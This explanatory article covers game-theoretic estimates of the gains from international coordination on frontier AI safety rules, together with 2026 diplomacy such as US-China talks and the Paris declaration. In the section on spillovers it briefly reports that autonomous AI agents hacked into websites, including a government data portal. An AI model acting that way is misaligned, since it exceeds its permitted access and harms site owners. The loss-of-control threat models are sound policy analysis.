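# Estimated gains from international coordination on frontier AI safety rules

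## What a gain from coordination is and how it is measured

Frontier AI safety rules are binding requirements on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models. A government might require developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, meet a security standard, report serious incidents, or hold back development for a time. A rule is unilateral if a government sets it for its own developers without any commitment from other countries, and joint if several countries agree on it and apply it to their developers together.

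The gain from coordination is the countries' welfare under the best joint rule minus their welfare when each chooses its rule alone. Game theorists call the result of separate choices the Nash outcome. In it, each country does what is best for itself given what the others do, so none has a reason to change its rule. Welfare here includes all the benefits and harms of AI to people, including its effects on safety and growth, minus any losses caused by the rules.

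No one has measured this gain for AI, because there is no joint rule on frontier models and the catastrophe that most worries supporters of such rules has not happened. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, through game theory, simulations, laboratory experiments, studies of other treaties, and a long literature on whether countries gain by setting monetary and fiscal policy together.

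### Why one country's rule matters to another

A spillover is the effect of one country's rule on another country's welfare. Without spillovers, countries would gain nothing from coordinating their rules. Frontier AI rules create several kinds of spillover.

The most discussed source of gains from coordination is shared risk. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the American company OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its autonomous agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. A stricter American rule on containing agents might have protected that portal at no cost to Australia. An American regulator who counts only American interests ignores this benefit, and so picks a weaker rule than the two countries would pick together. The same holds, with far higher stakes, for a loss of control over AI that harms people everywhere.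 Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, raised the related danger that agents could get into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, in which case it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

Under rivalry, a rule that slows a country's developers or raises their costs may hand customers or military advantage to a competitor abroad, and some of the regulated activity may move to places the rule does not reach (leakage). KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) recounts that President Trump has long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against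 "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes regulation helps its rivals will regulate less than it otherwise would, whether or not the belief is right.

Coordination can also reduce duplicated testing and paperwork. A developer that sells in many countries may have to run different tests and file a different report in each. A common standard saves that money even if no country becomes any stricter. The declaration that six governments and ten companies signed in Paris in November 2026 partly aims at such a standard. The signatories undertook to build a common framework for evaluating models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The drawback is that if regulators settle on a poor test, every country will use it.

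### Two countries and one number

The gain from an international agreement should be measured against what countries would do separately. Comparing the agreement with a world without rules would credit it with things that countries would do anyway. An AI catastrophe would hurt the citizens of the country that caused it, so its government has a selfish reason to regulate. The European Union and several American states have already passed laws without waiting for China.

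In a model with two identical countries, A and B, each country chooses how strict its rule is, a number s. Strictness places a burden of cs²/2 on the country that adopts it, so each further unit adds more burden than the one before. Each unit of strictness in either country also lowers the shared risk, a benefit worth h to each country. Country A's welfare is therefore h(s_A + s_B) − cs_A²/2, and B's is h(s_A + s_B) − cs_B²/2.

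Acting alone, A raises its strictness s until the cost of one more unit, cs, equals its benefit to A, h. A therefore stops at s = h/c, whatever B does. Each unit also benefits B by h, but A has no reason to count that. If the two countries choose together, they count both benefits, so a unit is worth 2h and the best joint rule is s = 2h/c in both countries, twice as strict. The table gives welfare in units of h²/c.

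| Situation | Strictness of A | Strictness of B | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A acts | h/c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both act separately (Nash outcome) | h/c | h/c | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Joint rule | 2h/c | 2h/c | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The gain from coordination is 4 − 3 = 1. Comparing the joint rule with no rules would give 4, which is four times the actual gain. If h and c were both $10 billion (an invented figure), separate rules would make the world $30 billion better off than no rules, and the joint rule would add another $10 billion. When only A acts, B benefits more than A because B gets the safety and pays nothing.

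If the two countries are also rivals, each unit of strictness transfers an amount r, in market share or military advantage, from the country that adopts it to the other. A unit then brings its own country only h − r, so the strictness each country chooses separately falls to s = (h − r)/c. The best joint rule doesn't change, because r only moves value between the countries. World welfare is 4hs − cs² when both countries choose the same s, which gives (3h + r)(h − r)/c for separate choices and 4h²/c for the joint rule. The gain from coordination is the difference, (h + r)²/c.

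| Strength of rivalry | Separate strictness | World, separate rules | World, joint rule | Gain from coordination | Gain as a share of the whole improvement over no rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | h/c | 3 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| r = h/2 | h/(2c) | 1.75 | 4 | 2.25 | 56% |
| r = h | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

At r = h neither country regulates on its own, so comparing coordination with no rules gives the right answer only in that case. Much of the disagreement about the size of the gain is therefore about r, which is how much a country loses to its rivals by being careful. The example also assumes that a unit of strictness protects the other country as much as the one that adopts it. If the spillover is weaker, the gain is smaller.

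Suppose the countries agree on the joint rule, but B secretly goes back to the strictness it would have chosen alone. Without rivalry, B's welfare rises from 2 to 2.5 and A's falls to 1, below the 1.5 that A would have had with no agreement. With r = h/2, B gets 3.125 and A ends at −0.25, worse off than if neither country had regulated. In general, a country gains (h + r)²/(2c) by cheating, which equals its half of the gain from coordination, and an honest country that is cheated loses the same amount compared with the Nash outcome. Rivalry therefore increases both the gain from coordination and the temptation to cheat. In this example, a country that would keep its word should sign only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

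By definition, the gain cannot be negative for the countries taken together, since they could always agree to the rules they would have chosen separately. An actual agreement can still leave them worse off if one party cheats, or if the negotiators settle on a rule so strict that the forgone medicine, science and income outweigh the added safety. The countries may also gain unequally. The country with the most capable AI (the leader) has more to lose from a slower pace than the follower, so it may need a side payment before it accepts a rule that benefits the world as a whole.

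### The units of the estimates

Simulations of an AI race mostly give results in percentage points of catastrophe probability, the modelled chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control during a stated period. If a simulation puts that chance at 20% under separate rules and 15% under a joint rule, the gain from coordination is 5 points. This measure does not account for the cost of the rule, so a joint rule that stopped all development for twenty years might score very well.

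Game-theoretic models give payoffs, which are numbers on a scale that the modeller picks. Multiplying every payoff by ten makes the gain ten times as large without changing any country's choice. A payoff gain of 4 in one model therefore does not necessarily imply a greater benefit than a gain of 1 in another.

Economists who study other kinds of policy usually report gains as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year) or as a consumption equivalent, the percentage change in consumption that people would value as much as the policy. Both figures subtract costs. Some studies report a one-time gain and others a yearly gain, and 1% of GDP once is much less than 1% every year.

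Converting a gain from one unit to another requires an assumption that often affects the result more than the estimate does. With the same simulation, the value of the 5-point reduction in risk can vary tenfold depending on how much consumption the catastrophe would destroy. If it would permanently destroy a tenth of consumption, the reduction is worth about 0.5% of consumption before costs. If it would end all consumption, the reduction is worth 5% on the simplest calculation, and more if people dislike risk or if the calculation includes future generations.

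The last column of the rivalry table partly avoids this problem. It gives the share of the total improvement that countries can achieve only by acting together, which has no units and so doesn't change with the scale used. But the share can be calculated only if a study reports all three outcomes (no rules, separate rules and a joint rule), and it depends on what the modeller counted as welfare.

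### The rules that exist at the end of 2026

The baseline depends on the rules countries already have. The strongest are in the European Union, whose AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and run the well-known chatbots. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Although the Act is a joint rule among 27 member states, the Union counts as one country here, and it asked for no commitment from the United States or China. The Act also covers any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. This reduces the gain a treaty could add, because the Act already secures some of what a treaty would bring.

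In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not done the same, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari was still pressing it in late November to rein in the frontier laboratories. At the federal level, AI companies undertake to "self-police" under the White House Accord of September 2026, in the words of Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", though modellers have tried to estimate its effect.

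So far, the United States and China have agreed only to talk. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (the White House prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI) and to open a communication channel for incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

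The two governments had promised to hold their next exchange in November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would have been close to what a frontier safety rule covers. The Straits Times also quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, who thought an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

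Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. Even a written version would put no requirement on AI developers, because the agreement concerns armed forces.

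On the same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. Neither government has announced what the guardrails would contain, when they would be drafted or how they would be applied, KJZZ reports. Taken at face value, Trump's statement is a promise to negotiate a joint rule, which is notable from a president who had argued against regulation. The rivalry between the two countries has continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami.

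A wider group of governments has called for more in a joint statement. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September, with signatures from leaders of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The leaders called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also urged UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

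None of this is binding, and the signatories did not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. This seriously limits the gain, because the United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and a joint rule without them would leave most of the shared risk in place.

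France then gathered its own group in Paris on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that Bessent and representatives of Japan and the United Kingdom attended, but none of their governments was among the first signatories. Besides the common evaluation framework, developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, open the models to qualified independent experts and build mechanisms for shutting them down. Governments undertook to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*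 (2026). The complaint is fair by the definition above, because the signatories have made commitments that governments would need to make compulsory to create a joint rule.

### Three views of the gain

People who think the gain is large point to shared risk. The governments and companies that signed in Paris declared that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and the leaders behind the September call asked for an international institution on similar grounds. In the terms of the example, they believe that separate rules fall far short of the best joint one. Others think the gain is small because self-interest or unilateral rules can achieve most of what an agreement would. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim of the September call but objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to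 negotiate while the companies carry on. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the American government could restrain the leading developers now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against computer attacks and by making developers liable. (He was talking about speed and political will and put no figure on the gain, but if he is right, much of the benefit is available without a treaty.) A third group thinks the gain from any real agreement would be negative, and its most powerful members are in the Trump administration. Trump has vowed to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", on the ground that such rules would destroy the technology's potential, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". They object mainly to the progress that would be lost. The gain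 could also be negative if one country follows the rule while its rival cheats and pulls ahead, which worries many people who would welcome an agreement they could trust. Trump has also announced joint guardrails with Xi, so the camps are not fixed.

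## Game-theoretic models of a safety race

The disagreement over the size of the gain is partly about what a country would do if its rival slowed down, and what it would do if the rival did not. Game theorists study such questions by listing the players, each player's choices, and the payoffs for every combination of choices. They then look for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where no player could do better by changing only its own choice. These models can show when joint restraint leaves both players better off than racing, and whether each would stick to it without enforcement. Researchers can seldom use them to estimate how much better off the players would be, because no one has data for setting the payoffs.

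### Safety against speed

Most later models are based on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

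Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The three authors thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting safety.

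The authors solved the model again for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
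| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

When two teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, halving the enmity between them removes the danger completely, while going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80%. Giving teams more information increases the danger in every row of the table, which the researchers did not expect. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. If every team knows all the capabilities, the top team needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Its safety then equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a team that wins with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

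The only drawback of safety in this model is that it sets a team back in the race. If all teams chose full safety, the most capable would still win and there would be no disaster. Full safety is therefore always the best joint rule, and the gain from coordination equals the entire loss from disasters. In the first row, this gain is half the value of the winning AI. A model that counted delay as a loss to the world would give a smaller gain and might make a less strict rule best.

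The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states building a dangerous military technology, where the chance of winning depends on the size of the lead and the decisiveness of the race, m. A state whose net score is ahead by 0.1 wins 60% of the time if m is 4, and 88% of the time if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case where m is infinite.

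In the model, safety falls sharply as decisiveness (m) rises. Two states that know they are evenly matched choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. With enmity at 1, both states are fully safe if m is 2 or less. They choose a safety level of 0.5 at m = 4 and only 0.1 at m = 20, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. The reassuring effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge except in very decisive races. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built in part because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he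 had known the Germans would fail.

The analysis also covers the case where the loser of the race can cause a disaster. The more the loser's safety matters relative to the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state then makes sacrifices for safety that the other can undo. This is relevant to the United States and China because losing control of a Chinese model could cause harm worldwide even if American models were ahead. In that case, strict American rules alone can secure only part of the benefit, and the gain from a joint rule is larger.

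### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Game theorists disagree about which of two games an AI race resembles. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust game, each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. A promise to hold back won't work in a prisoner's dilemma without a penalty for breaking it, but may be enough in a trust game if each side believes it.

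*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. Critics of a pause, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, see a prisoner's dilemma. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and separately Robin Young, argued instead that a race makes both a loss of control and a war between great powers more likely, so restraint is the only sound strategy and the problem is trust. Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built a model that can represent either game, in which joint restraint becomes stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

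Roussel and colleagues' own model also allows for both. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its assumptions deserve scrutiny.

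Two states each choose whether to race or to pause. Five numbers determine the result:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's head start over the follower.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0, where a safe defeat is as good as a victory, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost C is the harm from losing control of the AI, which falls on both states. The value of a safe victory is 1, so C = 5 means a harm five times as large as that.
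- The uncertainty σ makes the outcome of the race depend more on luck and less on the gap.
- The safety level is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

Racing also gives a state a speed advantage over a rival that pauses. If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of an eventual safe victory. If only one pauses, the other's chance of winning rises to 82%, but the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to about 12%. Racing against a state that pauses is better than pausing only if C is below 1.59. If C is higher, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does.

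If a state's rival is already racing, pausing cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 18% and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because the racer will probably win. The state therefore pauses only if C is above 8.86. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, its decision depends on whether it trusts its rival to pause too.

Roussel and colleagues derive four "worlds" from such thresholds. The table gives an example of each, all with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The gain is the two states' combined gain, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

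| World | Example | Nash outcome | What an agreement must supply | Gain from coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Equal states, C = 1 | Both race | Enforcement | 0.45 |
| Trust | Equal states, C = 5 | Both pause, or both race | Assurance that the other will pause | 1.65 or 0 |
| Subversion | Leader ahead by 0.3, C = 2 | Leader pauses, follower races | Payment to the follower, or enforcement | 0.14 |
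| Safe harmony | Equal states, C = 10 | Both pause | Nothing | 0 |

In the preemption world, each state gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.28 if both race. But a state that secretly races while its rival pauses gets 0.57, and the rival gets only 0.06. The states therefore face the prisoner's dilemma that the sceptics describe. Both gain from an agreement to pause, but it will collapse unless the penalty for breaking it is more than 0.07.

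In the trust world, a state that breaks a joint pause gets 0.08 instead of 0.5, so neither has a reason to cheat. An agreement helps the states reach the better of two stable outcomes. Its value depends on which outcome they would have reached without it, which the game does not determine. Two governments gain 1.65 from a treaty if suspicion would otherwise have kept them from pausing, and nothing if they would have paused anyway. Diplomacy short of a treaty, such as the dialogue that the United States and China began in 2026, could in principle secure the whole gain here.

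Subversion arises when the leader is far enough ahead that it can be careful. In the example, the follower has a 5% chance of winning if it pauses and 18% if it races, so it races. A joint pause would raise the leader's payoff by 0.19 and lower the follower's by 0.05. The world as a whole gains, but the follower will refuse unless the leader gives it something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. They found that the pact is sometimes self-enforcing. If technological leadership is very valuable, though, the pact works only when the gap between the rivals is moderate.

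The harmony world supports the view that coordination adds little, because both states pause out of self-interest and a treaty would only formalize what they already do. Greater danger (a higher C) makes a treaty more valuable only until each state would pause without one. Between equal states that would otherwise race, the gain from a joint pause rises steadily with C, to about 2.8 at C = 8.8, then drops to zero just above 8.86.

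The thresholds are only as reliable as the parameter values used to calculate them. A smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) lowers them from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91, and more uncertainty about the race (σ = 0.2) lowers them to 0.76 and 2.16. Restraint becomes easier in both cases.

The 15% risk from racing is harder to defend. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Respondents were judging AI in general, not how much of the danger a pause would remove, and the model assumes that a pause removes all of it. The 15% also determines how much speed a state gains by racing. The trust world would run from C = 2.93 to 5.16 if the figure were 5%, and from 0.58 to 21.3 if it were 30%. Like Armstrong and colleagues' model, this one leaves out the benefits lost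 through delay, so its gains are too high for anyone who expects AI to bring large benefits soon.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a stable moratorium may be closer than most people assume, because governments increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it doesn't establish whether any government puts C above 1.59, and a government can found a safety institute while racing.

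### Pacing when rivals can respond

In Roussel and colleagues' model, as in Armstrong and colleagues', each player chooses once. Real developers watch each other for years and can speed up when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models this behaviour with two profit-maximising firms. Fudenberg and Koh think their results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model governments.

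Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the chance per unit of time (the hazard) increases with the firm's distance above the threshold. If the firm stops, the danger continues until the threshold catches up, because the risky system still exists. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

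A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does, with α greater than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

Suppose that the firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. They could pace, which means that both advance at speed g and stay on the threshold forever. Profit then grows at g(α − β) with no danger. For each dollar of current profit, the value of this path is

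P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

They could also both race. Profit then grows faster, at α − β, but the hazard begins and rises as the firms leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the changing danger in an effective hazard λ, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount. With it, the value of racing is

R(0) = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when its denominator is no larger, so when r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ. Cancelling r and rearranging gives

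λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that the firms give up by pacing. They do better by pacing when the effective hazard is at least that large.

For example, let r = 0.10, α − β = 0.05, g = 0.5 and λ = 0.05, all per year. Pacing is then worth 1/0.075, or 13.3 years of current profit, and racing is worth 1/0.10, or 10 years, so the firms gain a third by pacing together. The condition is easily met because the hazard of 5% a year is double the 2.5% of growth that they forgo. These inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. With a hazard of 3%, the gain falls to 7%, and with a hazard of 1%, pacing would cost the firms a fifth of their value.

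Whether they would pace without an agreement depends on a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. If both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, which is why α − β appears in the condition for joint pacing. A firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth and gets no relief in return, so for it the relevant number is α. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.07, the two cutoffs are 2.5% and 6% a year, and there are three regions:

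| Effective hazard | Which strategies are in equilibrium | Value of an agreement to pace, for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Racing only | Negative |
| 2.5% to 6% | Both racing and pacing | Positive if they would otherwise race, zero if they would pace |
| Above 6% | Pacing only | Zero if they follow the pacing strategy |

The middle region is a trust game. In a numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm at the safety threshold with a small lead over a rival that races no matter what. The leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races. So it races, although two firms level at the threshold would get 0.4 each by pacing together. The middle region is (1 − g)β wide. Stronger rivalry widens it and faster safety research narrows it, so coordination can help most when rivals hurt each other badly and safety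 progresses slowly.

If the firms can see each other's every move, they can sustain pacing whenever it would make them better off, unlike in the preemption world of the one-shot model. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead, because its rival sees it and responds. Where racing is the only equilibrium, the danger is so low that the firms themselves prefer racing. The public may not, because the firms count only their lost profits and ignore the other victims of a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took account of some of those victims' losses. Governments presumably would, at least for their own citizens, though they may also care more than firms do about falling behind.

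The preemption problem returns when firms can hide their progress. Laboratories usually have more capable models than those they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a firm's capability only after a fixed delay L. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and keeps it. In the middle region, joint pacing can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than a critical length. With the invented numbers and a constant hazard of 5% above the threshold, the critical delay is about 15 years, far longer than any company keeps a model secret. At 3%, it is two years. If all the rates were ten times as high, as they might be with very fast AI progress, the critical delays would be a tenth as long, about 18 months and 10 weeks. When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, joint pacing can be sustained with any delay.

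Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone chooses only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the knowledge that a rival will see a breach and retaliate deters the breach. Their model fits an agreement between governments better, because the parties would keep watching each other after they signed, though how well they could do so is a separate question.

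Starting late also weakens the case for pacing. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, both firms keep racing even under the strategy that supports pacing in other cases, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and would be dangerous too. A joint rule could therefore be worth less the longer governments wait to agree on it.

### A rival that will race anyway

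Tan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive work. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost I and gets an asset worth V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, the first mover's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I and the other state's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. A state therefore deploys as soon as πV exceeds I, however large D is.

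If I = 1, V = 5, π = 0.9 and D = 50, the state that deploys first expects to lose 1.5, and the one that waits expects to lose 5. Each therefore hurries to deploy even though it expects a loss, a situation that Tan calls the "suicide region". If neither deployed, both would get zero, so the combined gain from a binding agreement to wait would be 6.5. A planner who cared about both states equally would deploy only if V were above 12.2.

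The catastrophe term cancels only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state doesn't, with the same probability of failure. He acknowledges this and contrasts his model with RAND's, in which the states decide before the race begins. His model therefore differs from that of Roussel and colleagues in degree. Their state can lower the risk from 15% to 12% by pausing alone, so it will pause if C is large enough, whereas Tan's state cannot lower the risk at all. Neither result is an argument against a joint rule, whose purpose is to change what the rival does. Tan's model implies one of the largest gains from coordination in this literature, but also the least hope that states will achieve it through goodwill.

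The danger gets worse if each state believes it is the more careful one. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. With D = 50, that 5-point difference is worth 2.5, which is more than the whole investment cost. Each state would then rather deploy a worthless system than let the other go first, so under these beliefs a higher D speeds up the race.

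Tan's main remedies are to make an unsafe deployer liable and to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the value would remove the incentive to deploy too early. That would be a large concession by the leader, and Tan's model does not explain why the leader would agree to it.

The most common objection to restraint also rests on his assumption that the winner takes everything. According to this argument, the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military and economic advantage, so no rational country would hold back. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote President Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world".

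The usual reply is that a shared catastrophe lowers the value of winning, because a country that wins by cutting corners may get a system it cannot control and so gain nothing. Roussel and colleagues' model supports this even when the winner's advantage is at its maximum (W = 1). In the model, two equal states will keep a joint pause if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.59 times the gap between victory and defeat. Many people would readily agree that human extinction meets this condition. A government that thinks living under its rival's domination is no better than extinction would disagree, and it would race at any level of shared danger.

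The objection therefore fails as a general claim about rational countries, but it may well describe particular governments. It holds if leaders think the risk from racing is small, see defeat as the end of their country, or are convinced that the rival will race regardless. Leonard Dung (one of Roussel's co-authors) and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have also questioned the premise that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile, will not use a risky technology unless it first catches up with the leader. In that case, a leader has less to fear from being careful than the objection assumes.

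### Weak floors and joint floors

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed that a bad rule can reduce safety even if everyone obeys it. In its game, one company creates a general-purpose AI model, another adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A regulator may set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

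In the simplest version of the model, only safety earns revenue. Suppose that each unit of safety in the final product brings in 2, which the companies split equally, and that each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the creator brings the model to a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist raises it to 1. Each earns 0.75. If the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, which it already exceeds, the creator does nothing and leaves the specialist to meet that requirement. The product's safety falls to 0.8, the creator's profit rises to 0.8, and the specialist's falls to 0.16.

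Suppose instead that the regulator requires the creator to reach 1 and the finished product to reach 2. Safety doubles compared with no regulation, and both companies earn 1 instead of 0.75. Each had been doing too little because half of the revenue from its effort went to the other. The two floors commit them to what they would have agreed to if they had trusted each other. Laufer and colleagues found the backfiring effect in a wide range of settings, including some where the companies must also invest in performance.

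The result doesn't carry over directly to a treaty, because countries are not stages in a supply chain. It could apply where a rule in one country covers firms that build on models from another. If European law made only the European firms that adapt American models responsible for safety, the American developers would have a reason to do less safety work themselves. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by also putting duties on the providers of the models.

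## Simulations of unilateral and joint restraint

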